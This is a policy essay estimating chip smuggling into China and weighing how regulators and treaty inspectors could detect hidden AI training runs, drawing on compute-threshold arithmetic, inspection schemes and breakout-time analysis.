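Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed a month earlier, but had not formally told it to stop. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that the company had become concerned during inspections. He said Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia see "some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate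 scrutiny over AI and national security*). He accepted that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but still defended the belief that Megaspeed had not. If the manufacturer can visit a customer's data centres and still not determine where more than a third of the chips went, outside estimates will inevitably be rough.

Epoch AI estimated total smuggling by discounting the alleged cases by about 20% for inaccurate reporting, then dividing by the share of smuggling that comes to light. That share is unknown, so Epoch AI used a median of 25% and a 90% range of 10–80%, though a note in the same report gives the range as 10–60%. It drew on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, of which about 25% and 33% come to light, respectively. It expected a larger share of chip smuggling than of drug smuggling to come to light, because catching a repeat offender can expose years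 of earlier shipments.

In a rough calculation, the midpoint assumptions for Supermicro, Megaspeed and all of the smaller cases give about 190,000 H100e, or 150,000 after the discount. The total is then about 1.5 million if a tenth of smuggling is detected, 600,000 if a quarter is, and 190,000 if 80% is. Epoch AI's full diversion model has a similar range, with a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate accounts for most of the uncertainty.

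The resale model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. In the summer of 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors of banned chips and the *New York Times* found nearly 100. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, gives about 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to around 145,000. Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 700,000 H100e over both years, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

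Together the models give the median of 660,000 H100e cited earlier, a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined the models by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to the diversion model. Averaging narrows the interval because a high draw from one model is often paired with a low draw from the other. This is reasonable if the models' errors are independent, but they may not be, since both models rely on press investigations and share a few cases. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

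Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, made a similar estimate. These are the medians:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 H100e (136,000 chips) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 H100e (216,000 chips) | 452,000 H100e (378,000 chips) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e (169,000 chips) | 480,000 H100e (280,000 chips) | 663,000 H100e (466,000 chips) |

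The chip counts are closer than the H100e figures because Epoch AI thinks smugglers carried newer models. For 2025 it assumed a roughly even split between the Hopper generation and the faster Blackwells. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would provide, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI modelled the resale market largely as CNAS had.

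### Have the controls failed?

Export controls have failed to deny China the ability to train frontier models. By the median estimate, the smuggled chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 11 days if somebody gathered them in one place. By the low estimate of 290,000 H100 equivalents, the same run would take less than a month.

It is harder to say whether export controls have preserved an adequate lead. On Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling, the rest of the world had about nine times as much compute as China at the end of 2025. Had the smuggled chips stayed outside China, the ratio would have been about 14 to 1. The actual ratio is nearly 12 to 1 at the low end of Epoch AI's interval for smuggling and about 6 to 1 at the high end. If China's stock grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's recently did, the median amount of smuggling put China about five months ahead of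 where it would otherwise have been, and the high estimate would put it ten months ahead.

A government that wanted a lead of 10 to 1 would have set its tolerance at about 500,000 H100e. If Epoch AI's estimate is roughly lognormal, there is about a two-in-three chance that smugglers exceeded this, so the government could not show with 90% confidence whether the leak was tolerable.

There is decent evidence that the controls still restrict access to chips. Buyers pay smugglers up to double the normal price, which they would be unlikely to do if the chips were easy to buy. If the Supermicro servers' price of about $18,000 per H100e is typical, the smuggled stock would have cost about $12 billion at the manufacturer's price, and the premium would have added another $6–12 billion. Chinese companies also paid heavily for legal chips. Before April 2025, they spent almost $18 billion on the H20,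 a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with the controls, and got only about 220,000 H100e, at around $80,000 each. However, the H20's fast memory makes it better at running models than this measure suggests.

Critics of current enforcement focus on who gets the chips and how capable they are. CSET concludes that large-scale smuggling undermines the controls. ChinaTechNews.com's *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that 15 national security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department in November 2026 to investigate what Nvidia knew about chip smuggling. They warned that smuggling threatens the American lead in AI and could strengthen China's military. Smuggled chips may also matter more than their one-third share of China's compute suggests. It takes nearly seven H20s to match the 8-bit speed of one H100, and a lab that wants to train a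 frontier model would much rather have a few thousand Blackwells than a far larger number of H20s.

Both sides can be right because they judge the controls against different aims. The controls make compute scarcer and more expensive in China, but a well-funded Chinese lab can still get enough to train a large model. Someone who cares about the length of the American lead should find the trend more worrying than the total, since leakage tripled between 2024 and 2025 by Epoch AI's median estimates. The growth may not continue, because part of it came from the ban on the H20, which gave buyers a reason to smuggle, and investigators have since disrupted several large operations.

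### Licensed sales

The US also licenses some chip exports to China. A licensed H200 has the same peak 8-bit speed as a smuggled H100, so it shrinks the lead by as much. In the formula above, licensed chips add to $B$ and leave less room for smuggled ones. Under a 10-to-1 target, licences for 500,000 H200s would leave almost no room for smuggling.

Policy on such sales has changed direction repeatedly. The Commerce Department required licences for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, after which the Chinese government restricted H20 imports itself. In December 2025 the Trump administration moved to approve sales of the much faster H200, with a 25% fee for the US government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes this as the end of a bipartisan consensus that restricting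 China's access was essential. It could also be described as a change of aim from denying China the chips to raising their cost, since a 25% fee makes no sense as part of a policy of denial. The fee raises costs less than the smugglers' premium does.

If a Chinese company can lawfully buy as many H200s as it wants, a smuggled H200 does little extra harm, because it mostly replaces one the company would have bought anyway. Smugglers then have reason to concentrate on chips that no licence covers, such as Blackwells. Epoch AI found signs of substitution between legal and smuggled chips in July 2025, when demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall after the H20 became legal again. It could not tell whether demand recovered once China restricted imports.

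As of December 2026, China can buy almost no H200s legally. The United States still allows sales case by case, but Nvidia has stopped making the chip and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Nvidia did earn $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Each smuggled H200 now probably adds nearly its full computing power to China's stock, because it doesn't replace an H200 the buyer would have bought legally.

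### Rented chips

Chinese developers can also use the internet to rent chips located in other countries. American rules generally allow this, subject to restrictions on certain uses and checks against sanctions lists. Epoch AI's estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, so it excludes these rented chips.

Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, opened the December hearing by citing reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He called this unacceptable (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Ownership of such chips can be hard to follow. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia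 AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns*).

An exporting government has to count chip-years if it wants to include rentals in the tolerance. A Chinese lab that rents 100,000 H100e in Malaysia for a year can do as much training as it could with the same number of smuggled chips in that time. But the smuggled chips might work for another four years, whereas the government could cut off the rented ones by changing the rules. A cloud company also keeps records of its customers, though a customer may hide behind a shell company. These differences are a reason to tolerate more rented compute than smuggled compute if the aim is a long-term lead. They matter little if the aim is denial, because a lab can train a model in a few months and copy it home before anyone ends the contract.

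### The Chip Security Act

Congress has not yet passed the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reports that by July the Senate planned to add the act and two related measures to the annual defence bill. On December 3 Scott agreed to attach all three. Faisal notes that this was the last approval the sponsors needed, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The measures will therefore probably become law, but as of early December no exporter has to track its chips.

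The three bills affect different terms in the formula, and only the Chip Security Act addresses the leak directly. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and restrict remote access. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, which would limit China's domestic production. The last two acts would reduce the compute China can get without smuggling and so increase the leak that can be tolerated, although a ban on legal sales would also give buyers more reason to smuggle.

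The Commerce Department would choose how exporters have to track their chips. The options include inspections, company attestations and location signals, according to Newsroom America. Any of these could reveal a diversion, but disabling a diverted chip would require a separate mechanism. Rehman objects that the inspections need not be random, so an owner could hide evidence of diversion before the auditors arrive. Nvidia's experience at Megaspeed suggests this worry is realistic.

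The committee's text requires a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". It doesn't specify an amount of diverted compute, a time limit or a level of confidence. An exporter could comply by using the best practicable tracking while 500,000 H100e a year still reached China. The Commerce Department could set these numbers when it writes the rules, for instance by requiring a 90% chance of detecting a leak above 50,000 H100e a year within six months. The department would first have to decide which of the three aims it is pursuing.

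## Domestic licensing and the single hidden training run

A licensing rule is meant to stop anyone from training a powerful model without the regulator's knowledge. The total number of unregistered chips in the country matters less than whether one developer can gather enough of them for a large run.

Even a million unregistered H100e would do the rule no harm if 10,000 unconnected firms owned 100 each, but one firm with about 3% of them could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three months. The tolerance is therefore a limit on the largest unreported run:

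$$\max_i C_i \le U^*$$

where $C_i$ is the computation in unreported run $i$.

Late discovery is also less useful than it is under export controls. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that after an illegal run, people can copy the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) undetected and use them on consumer chips.

### The law in December 2026

The laws in force in the European Union and the United States require reports from developers, but none requires a developer to get permission before training a model.

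The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and their main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish safety frameworks and must report critical incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither state law requires a developer to announce a training run before starting it.

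*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three frontier AI proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Rule | Status | Main requirement | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports | No |
| SB 53 | In force | Safety framework, incident reports | No |
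| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Safety framework, incident reports | No |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Evaluation by independent organisations | Yes, before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government tests before internal or external use | Commerce Secretary could block release |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Evaluation by independent organisations | No general requirement, but government could block dangerous models |

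Only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, and it would license a model's release rather than its training. A company that secretly trained a model and kept it for its own use might never have to apply. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to regulating the training run. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, set bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which could include compute. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill with duties that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

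Reporting and licensing laws both fail when a developer crosses the compute threshold without the regulator finding out. This can happen even when the developer is honest, because people count training compute differently. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains that most estimates include only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU also counts fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data. A model could therefore exceed 10^25 FLOP by the EU's method but not by the usual one. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for narrowing such gaps.

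$U^*$ doesn't have to equal the legal threshold. The law journal article describes a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, and a filter can miss a marginal case without much harm. The EU's threshold is now about one-fiftieth of the largest known training run. Missing one run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would be an enforcement failure but probably not a disaster, while missing a run of 10^27 FLOP would defeat the law's purpose.

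### From a threshold to a number of chips

Rearranging the earlier formula for total computation gives the number of chips that a run of $H$ operations needs:

$$N = \frac{H}{r \times u \times t}$$

At 10^15 16-bit operations per second and 40% utilisation, an H100 performs 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 32,000 H100s, and one of 10^25 takes about 3,200. These are 0.16% and 0.016% of a world stock of 20 million H100e.

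The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | H100s for 10^26 FLOP | H100s for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| 30 days instead | 96,000 | 9,600 |
| One year instead | 7,900 | 790 |
| 30% utilisation instead | 43,000 | 4,300 |
| 50% utilisation instead | 26,000 | 2,600 |
| 8-bit arithmetic instead | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| One year, 8-bit and 50% utilisation | 3,200 | 320 |

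A training run that takes a hurried developer 96,000 chips could take a patient and efficient one 3,200. Run length affects the number of chips needed the most, and utilisation the least, because few developers will do much better or worse than 40%.

A limit on cluster size alone would miss some training runs. A cluster of 32,000 H100s peaks at about 6.4 × 10^19 operations per second, even with 8-bit arithmetic, so it would have fallen below Executive Order 14110's cluster threshold of 10^20. Yet it could have completed a run of 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for models, in three months.

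Monitoring has to limit the number of chips multiplied by the time they run. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million H100-days. A regulator can't be sure which number format a developer is using, so it should assume an efficient one when setting the alarm. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, the limit is about 1.2 million H100-days. A developer using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation would set off this alarm when its run was 40% complete, which would give the regulator time to act.

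Cloud companies already have the necessary data because they bill by the chip-hour. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends that the US government require them to verify who their large customers are. As Ansari describes the proposal, providers would also add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold, without seeing the customer's data or code.

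But lawful work can also exceed a limit on chip-days. A company that uses 100,000 H100s to answer users' questions would reach 1.2 million H100-days in 12 days without training anything. The regulator can use the count to identify companies that could have carried out a large training run, but needs some other way to learn whether they did.

### Shavit's inspections

Shavit's 2023 paper introduced the idea of working back from a compute threshold to a number of inspections. Shavit treats the developer as a covert adversary and asks what checks would catch it.

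In the first part of the scheme, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would interrupt the chip at random moments, about once every ten days, and copy the part of the model's weights in its memory. The owner would store the copy, and the chip would record only a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies those weights without revealing them. The timing has to be random because an owner who could predict a snapshot could swap in harmless weights just before it.

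The developer would also keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When an inspector found a fingerprint on a chip, the developer would have to prove that one of its declared runs had produced the matching weights. Shavit hopes that nobody could invent a false transcript leading to exactly those weights. Proving this without revealing trade secrets or repeating the whole run was an open problem when Shavit wrote, and Ansari lists proof-of-training among the mechanisms that still need research.

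Inspectors would physically examine a random sample of chips, since an owner with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its firmware. They would check the serial number, read the stored fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. They would use chip sales records to determine how many chips the owner had.

They need to find only one chip from the illegal run. To have a probability $p$ of doing so, they must inspect $s$ chips in each monitoring period:

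$$s \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left(1-\frac{H}{aTC}\left(1-e^{-fT_m}\right)\right)} \times \frac{T_m}{T}$$

Here $C$ is the number of chips the owner has, $a$ is the number of operations a chip performs per day, $T$ is the length of the run in days, $T_m$ is the length of the monitoring period in days, and $f$ is the number of snapshots per day. $H/aT$ is the smallest number of chips that could complete the run in time, so $H/aTC$ is the share of the owner's chips that took part. The factor $1-e^{-fT_m}$ is the chance that a participating chip took a snapshot during the period, which is 95% for a 30-day period with a snapshot every ten days.

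Suppose an owner with 100,000 H100s spends a year on a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. At full speed the run occupies about 4,000 chips, or 4% of the stock. Each inspection has a 3.8% chance of finding evidence, and the chance that 60 inspections all miss is 0.962^60, or about 10%. Sixty inspections a year are therefore enough for 90% confidence.

Shavit's figures for other cases, also at 90% confidence, show how quickly the burden rises as the threshold falls:

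| Size of run (FLOP) | Inspections a year, owner with 1,000 chips | Owner with 100,000 chips | Owner with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.56 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could find any run of roughly 10^25 FLOP in a world with 10 million chips three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. With 20 million H100s, the same formula gives about 150 inspectors for runs of 10^25 FLOP and 15 for runs of 10^26. These estimates are conservative in one respect, because Shavit assumes that chips run at full speed. A run at 40% utilisation would need 2.5 times as many chips and be that much easier to find.

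Labour is clearly not the obstacle, but the guarantee has weaknesses. One is that it lets some violations go undetected. It covers only runs of at least $2H$, because a snapshot taken during the first $H$ operations doesn't prove that the developer went on to break the limit. Shavit argues that missing a run of less than double the limit may not matter much, since models improve slowly with extra compute. The law could thus forbid runs above 10^26 FLOP while inspectors promised to find only those above 2 × 10^26.

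The inspectors would also discover the run up to 30 days after it ended. To catch a run in progress, Shavit suggests lowering the inspectors' threshold and sampling continuously. Setting their threshold at a tenth of the legal one would require about ten times as many inspections.

The most serious problem is chips that lack the firmware. Shavit acknowledged that the hundreds of thousands of chips sold by that time limited how small a training run inspectors could reliably detect. Manufacturers have since sold about 20 million H100e without the firmware, so at present the scheme could not guarantee that inspectors would detect a run, however large.

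Monitoring a data centre's power use requires no new chips. Training makes many chips work and pause in step, which produces a rhythm in the power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that tracks this rhythm in simulated data. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs that the operator had declared as inference (running a finished model), with a 1% false-alarm rate.

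They also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only one worked, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training, the disguise also raised the compute needed to reach the same model quality by 93–267%. If that increase held at the frontier, a run that normally takes 32,000 H100s for 90 days would need between 62,000 and 118,000 over the same period. The meter would then help even when it failed to detect the run, because the developer would have to obtain more chips to evade it. The results still need testing in real data centres, and the method can only find training at a site the regulator already monitors.

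### Runs divided among cloud providers

Several chip owners could each contribute a little to the same run, so an inspector who sampled only one would see too small a share to detect the run. Shavit proposes sampling all of them as if they were a single owner. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, develop a similar answer for rented chips. They compare the problem to "structuring" in finance, where people break up large payments to avoid reporting rules. A developer might divide a run into successive or parallel jobs, or disguise it as other work.

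The proposal assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, and that these companies verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body. The companies would flag a job as possible training if it exceeded a limit on total computation, speed or the data rate between machines. Because an illegal run might be split into many pieces, the limit on total computation would be only about 10^24 operations, compared with a legal threshold of 10^26. The central body would add up each customer's flagged jobs across all providers and treat parallel jobs as one run if they exchanged a lot of data.

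Seferis and Fist aim to make a hidden run too slow to be useful, rather than impossible. They note that frontier runs typically last about 100 days and assume that no developer will accept more than about 18 months. If evasion stretches the run to three years or more, they call the result "effectively safe", because the frontier will have advanced by then. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over three years needs only about 2,600 H100s at 40% utilisation, so they in effect tolerate a hidden stock of about that size.

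Seferis and Fist argue that fake activity can't disguise a training run, because it only adds to what the provider measures and can't reduce the computation, speed or communication that training requires. This is persuasive for a job the provider can measure, but it doesn't help tell training from inference, which can use far more compute in total than training did. Most large lawful deployments would exceed at least one of the limits. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because so few companies are involved. They support the scheme by reasoning through possible cases and have not tested it on real cloud records, so nobody knows how many inspections it would cause.

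The scheme also depends on recognising when separate jobs come from the same customer. Ansari reports a game-theoretic analysis by the research organisation RAND, which found that someone could in theory hide the training of BLOOM, a model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 10,000 jobs of that size. RAND also observed that customer checks don't rely on a compute threshold, because they reveal who the user is and what the user intends. Dividing a run gains the developer little if providers check identities properly and share their records. Without both, each provider sees only a small, lawful customer. Ansari adds that billing records don't cover chips a company runs on its own premises, so the regulator would need other data on any developer with its own data centres.

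Seferis and Fist say their method would fail if training could be split into separate jobs that hardly need to communicate. When they wrote, experiments had cut communication about 500-fold, but only with models of up to a billion parameters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) takes the threat more seriously. It argues that developers may become able to do frontier-scale training on scattered hardware arranged to escape registration, and that regulations must therefore be designed to catch this.

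Distributed training weakens the assumption that scattered chips are harmless. A thousand sites with 100 chips each pose little threat to a licensing rule if they belong to a thousand independent firms. If one developer controls them all and can train across them, the regulator has missed a cluster of 100,000 chips. The regulator should therefore apply the limit on chip-days to everything under common control, wherever the chips are.

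### Do firms need weaker checks than states?

Domestic regulators have help that treaty inspectors often lack. Employees may report a violation, auditors can examine accounts, and courts can order a company to hand over records. Shavit notes that regulators can also impose civil and criminal penalties. Ansari therefore recommends adapting chips' existing performance counters for domestic regulation where providers cooperate, even though the counters are too easy to manipulate for use in a treaty.

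The arithmetic supports this argument if the checks are independent. Suppose that employees, auditors and courts together have a 60% chance of exposing an illegal run. Technical monitoring then needs only a 75% chance of detecting it to bring the combined chance to 90%, because the chance that they and the monitoring all miss the run is 40% × 25%, or 10%.

The 60% is invented, and recent evidence on whether employees would report a violation is mixed. In September 2026 ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" in a letter urging the Senate to pass binding safety standards, so some employees do speak out. But the same letter complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about incidents with unreleased models. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the following month OpenAI fired three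 employees, one of whom believed the reason was that they had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Whatever the true reason, other employees may now hesitate to report a violation.

Courts can also restrict monitoring. Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* that forcing cloud companies to give the government access to users' data may be an unconstitutional search, especially if the users have encrypted it. Totals of chip-hours reveal much less than the contents of a training run, so a regulator may find the totals easier to collect.

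The larger the fine, the lower the probability of detection needed to deter a hidden training run. The RAISE Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, while Seferis and Fist put the cost of training a frontier model at around $100 million and rising. If a developer expects to gain $100 million from a hidden run, and would lose that gain on discovery but face no penalty beyond the fine, the probability of detection must exceed 99% to deter it. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. On the same assumptions, a 15% chance of detection would be enough to deter that company from a hidden run worth €100 million.

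Weaker checks are easiest to justify when the regulator already knows about the chips. A company that falsified the meters on 32,000 chips would need help from employees who might talk, and it would leave records that a court could demand. Neither safeguard helps much if the regulator doesn't know that the cluster exists, because it has no reason to seek a court order. A country can therefore accept domestic meters that are easier to tamper with, but it still needs a nearly complete register of large clusters.

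The case fails when a company acts with its government's consent. The government can classify the project, so that an employee who reveals it commits a crime. It can choose the auditors and decide not to prosecute. Its intelligence services can also help the company break hardware. Shavit also considers a government forcing several firms to contribute chips to a single run. The domestic regulator might know all about the run and not object, so the run might not break domestic law. Other countries would have no reason to trust that regulator's reports and would need technical checks that work against a state.

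## Arms-control agreements and breakout time

A state that catches another state breaking an AI agreement cannot take it to court. It can protest, impose sanctions, threaten force or leave the agreement, and each of these takes time to work. Nitze's standard of detection in time to respond therefore sets a minimum breakout time. Breakout time is the time a party needs, from the start of a violation, to reach the capability the agreement exists to prevent. It has to satisfy

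$$T_b > T_d + T_r$$

where $T_b$ is the breakout time, $T_d$ is the time the other parties take to detect the violation, and $T_r$ is the time they then take to stop it. Suppose inspectors need two years to find a secret data centre and the other parties need a further year to get it shut down. A cheat that needs four years to succeed will fail. One that needs two and a half years will succeed, although inspectors will have found the site six months before the end.

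A party can break out covertly or openly. In a covert breakout, it uses chips it has hidden. It probably has few of them, but the other parties have to discover the project before they can respond. In an open breakout, it quits the agreement or expels the inspectors and uses its declared chips for forbidden purposes. The other parties know within days, so $T_d$ is close to zero, but the party may have a hundred times as many chips as it could have hidden.

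Under a treaty, the tolerable undetected compute is the largest hidden stock whose breakout time still satisfies the condition. A party could also break out openly, so its visible chips need a similar limit unless the other parties can disable them.

### A year's warning from Iran

The best-known breakout standard comes from the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, compared with two or three months before the deal. They derived physical limits from that target, allowing Iran to enrich uranium with only about 5,000 centrifuges and keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium. The year covered only producing the material, and building a working weapon would have taken longer. The calculation also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, so it measured open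 breakout.

Critics objected to the length of the warning and questioned how the other parties would respond to it. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the US Congress in March 2015 that a one-year breakout time was very short and that Israel's own estimate was even shorter. He added that inspectors can document violations but can't stop them. The limits were also temporary. President Obama acknowledged that after about 13 years, with better centrifuges, Iran's breakout time could shrink almost to zero.

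Other critics thought Iran was more likely to build a secret plant than to dash for a bomb at a declared one. If Iran objected to an inspection of an undeclared site, settling the dispute could take up to 24 days, and the critics feared Iran would use that time to remove the evidence. Uranium is hard to clean up completely, and inspectors can find microscopic particles of it long afterwards, but chips leave no such residue. In 24 days, the owner of 100,000 hidden H100e could perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then move the servers elsewhere.

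The United States quit the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, a little over two years after it took effect. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year, and in early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put Iran's breakout time at about 12 days. A one-year standard gives a year's warning only while the party observes the limits behind it. After that, breakout time depends on what equipment the party still has and how fast it can add more.

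### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit known for its 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, has made the most detailed estimates of breakout for an AI agreement. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people, from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Its authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 3–15%, according to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*

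In the story, the two governments make their deal in 2029. They declare their chips, send inspectors to each other's data centres and pause all new training for about a year, though companies can keep running existing models. Most other countries join. Training then resumes at a controlled pace, with nearly all research made public. By 2035 AI systems match top human experts in every field, and the parties pause again to work on making the systems trustworthy.

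The authors most want to control an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. They think an unrestricted race would take about a year to go from an AI that can fully automate coding to superintelligence. A hidden project's breakout time therefore depends on how fast it can do research, rather than on how soon it could complete a training run of a certain size, which was the forbidden capability under domestic licensing.

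### How much China could hide

The AI Futures Project's covert-project analysis estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval), according to a reader who quotes it in the discussion of *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work*. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal, that both governments act competently, and that the United States never gets unambiguous evidence. One of the plan's authors puts the median at roughly 0.5% and thinks the United States could probably hide a similar amount, though the team has studied that case less closely.

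Several other percentages are in circulation, and they measure different things:

| Share of world compute | Chips, if the world has 200 million H100e | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 500,000 | The covert project in the scenario |
| 0.5% | 1 million | Median estimate of what China could divert |
| About 1% | 2 million | The most each side thinks the other could be hiding after the first year |
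| 1.4% | 2.8 million | Top of the 80% interval |
| 1.5% | 3 million | Scott Alexander's figure for what could remain hidden |

The 1.5% figure comes from *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario. He says that the parties can track down 98.5% of existing chips, and then assumes that China has hidden as much as it can. It is therefore best read as a rounded upper bound, and is three times the median and slightly above the top of the interval.

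It is also easy to confuse with the project's median in chips, which is 1.5 million H100e, or 0.5% of a world stock of 300 million. In the scenario, the world stock is about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. Hamamoto reports that 0.001% of world compute is about 2,800 H100e when the declarations come in, which implies a stock of 280 million. These figures are consistent if the stock grows during the year.

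All of these estimates are low by present standards. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 3% of world compute into China by the end of 2025, which is six times the share that the AI Futures Project thinks China could hide from a competent search. A determined inspectorate might find smuggled chips, but the project is still counting on governments to track chips far better than they do now.

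### How slowly a hidden project would move

Research compute limits the speed of AI progress because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and automated researchers also need chips to run. The AI Futures Project guesses that a project with a tenth of the compute would go through an intelligence explosion six times more slowly, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8 times.

In the scenario about half of the world's 200 million H100e go to AI research, so a covert project with 500,000 has 200 times less. That is 2.3 factors of ten. If the same rule holds for each of them, the slowdown is

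$$6^{\log_{10} 200} = 6^{2.3} \approx 62$$

With 3.5 or 8 in place of 6, the answer is 18 or 120. The same calculation for other sizes of project gives:

| Hidden stock (H100e) | Compared with 100 million | Times slower | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 500 times less | 126 | 29–274 |
| 500,000 | 200 times less | 62 | 18–120 |
| 1 million | 100 times less | 36 | 12–64 |
| 3 million | 33 times less | 15 | 7–24 |

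If an explosion at full speed takes a year, the scenario's covert project would need about 60 years. A project with Alexander's 1.5% would need about 15 years, which fits his report that the team expects it to take "somewhere north of a decade".

The sixfold figure is a guess about a single factor of ten, and most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. The extrapolation assumes that the same ratio holds for the second factor of ten and beyond, but nobody has any evidence that it does. A project with very few chips might be unable to run some experiments at all, which would make it slower than the rule predicts, or clever people might matter more when chips are scarce, which would make it faster.

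The rule also treats the hidden stock of chips as constant. Over 60 years, the owner would have to keep smuggling in replacements for worn-out chips, and each shipment would risk detection. A 62-fold slowdown therefore suggests that the project would fail, rather than finish late.

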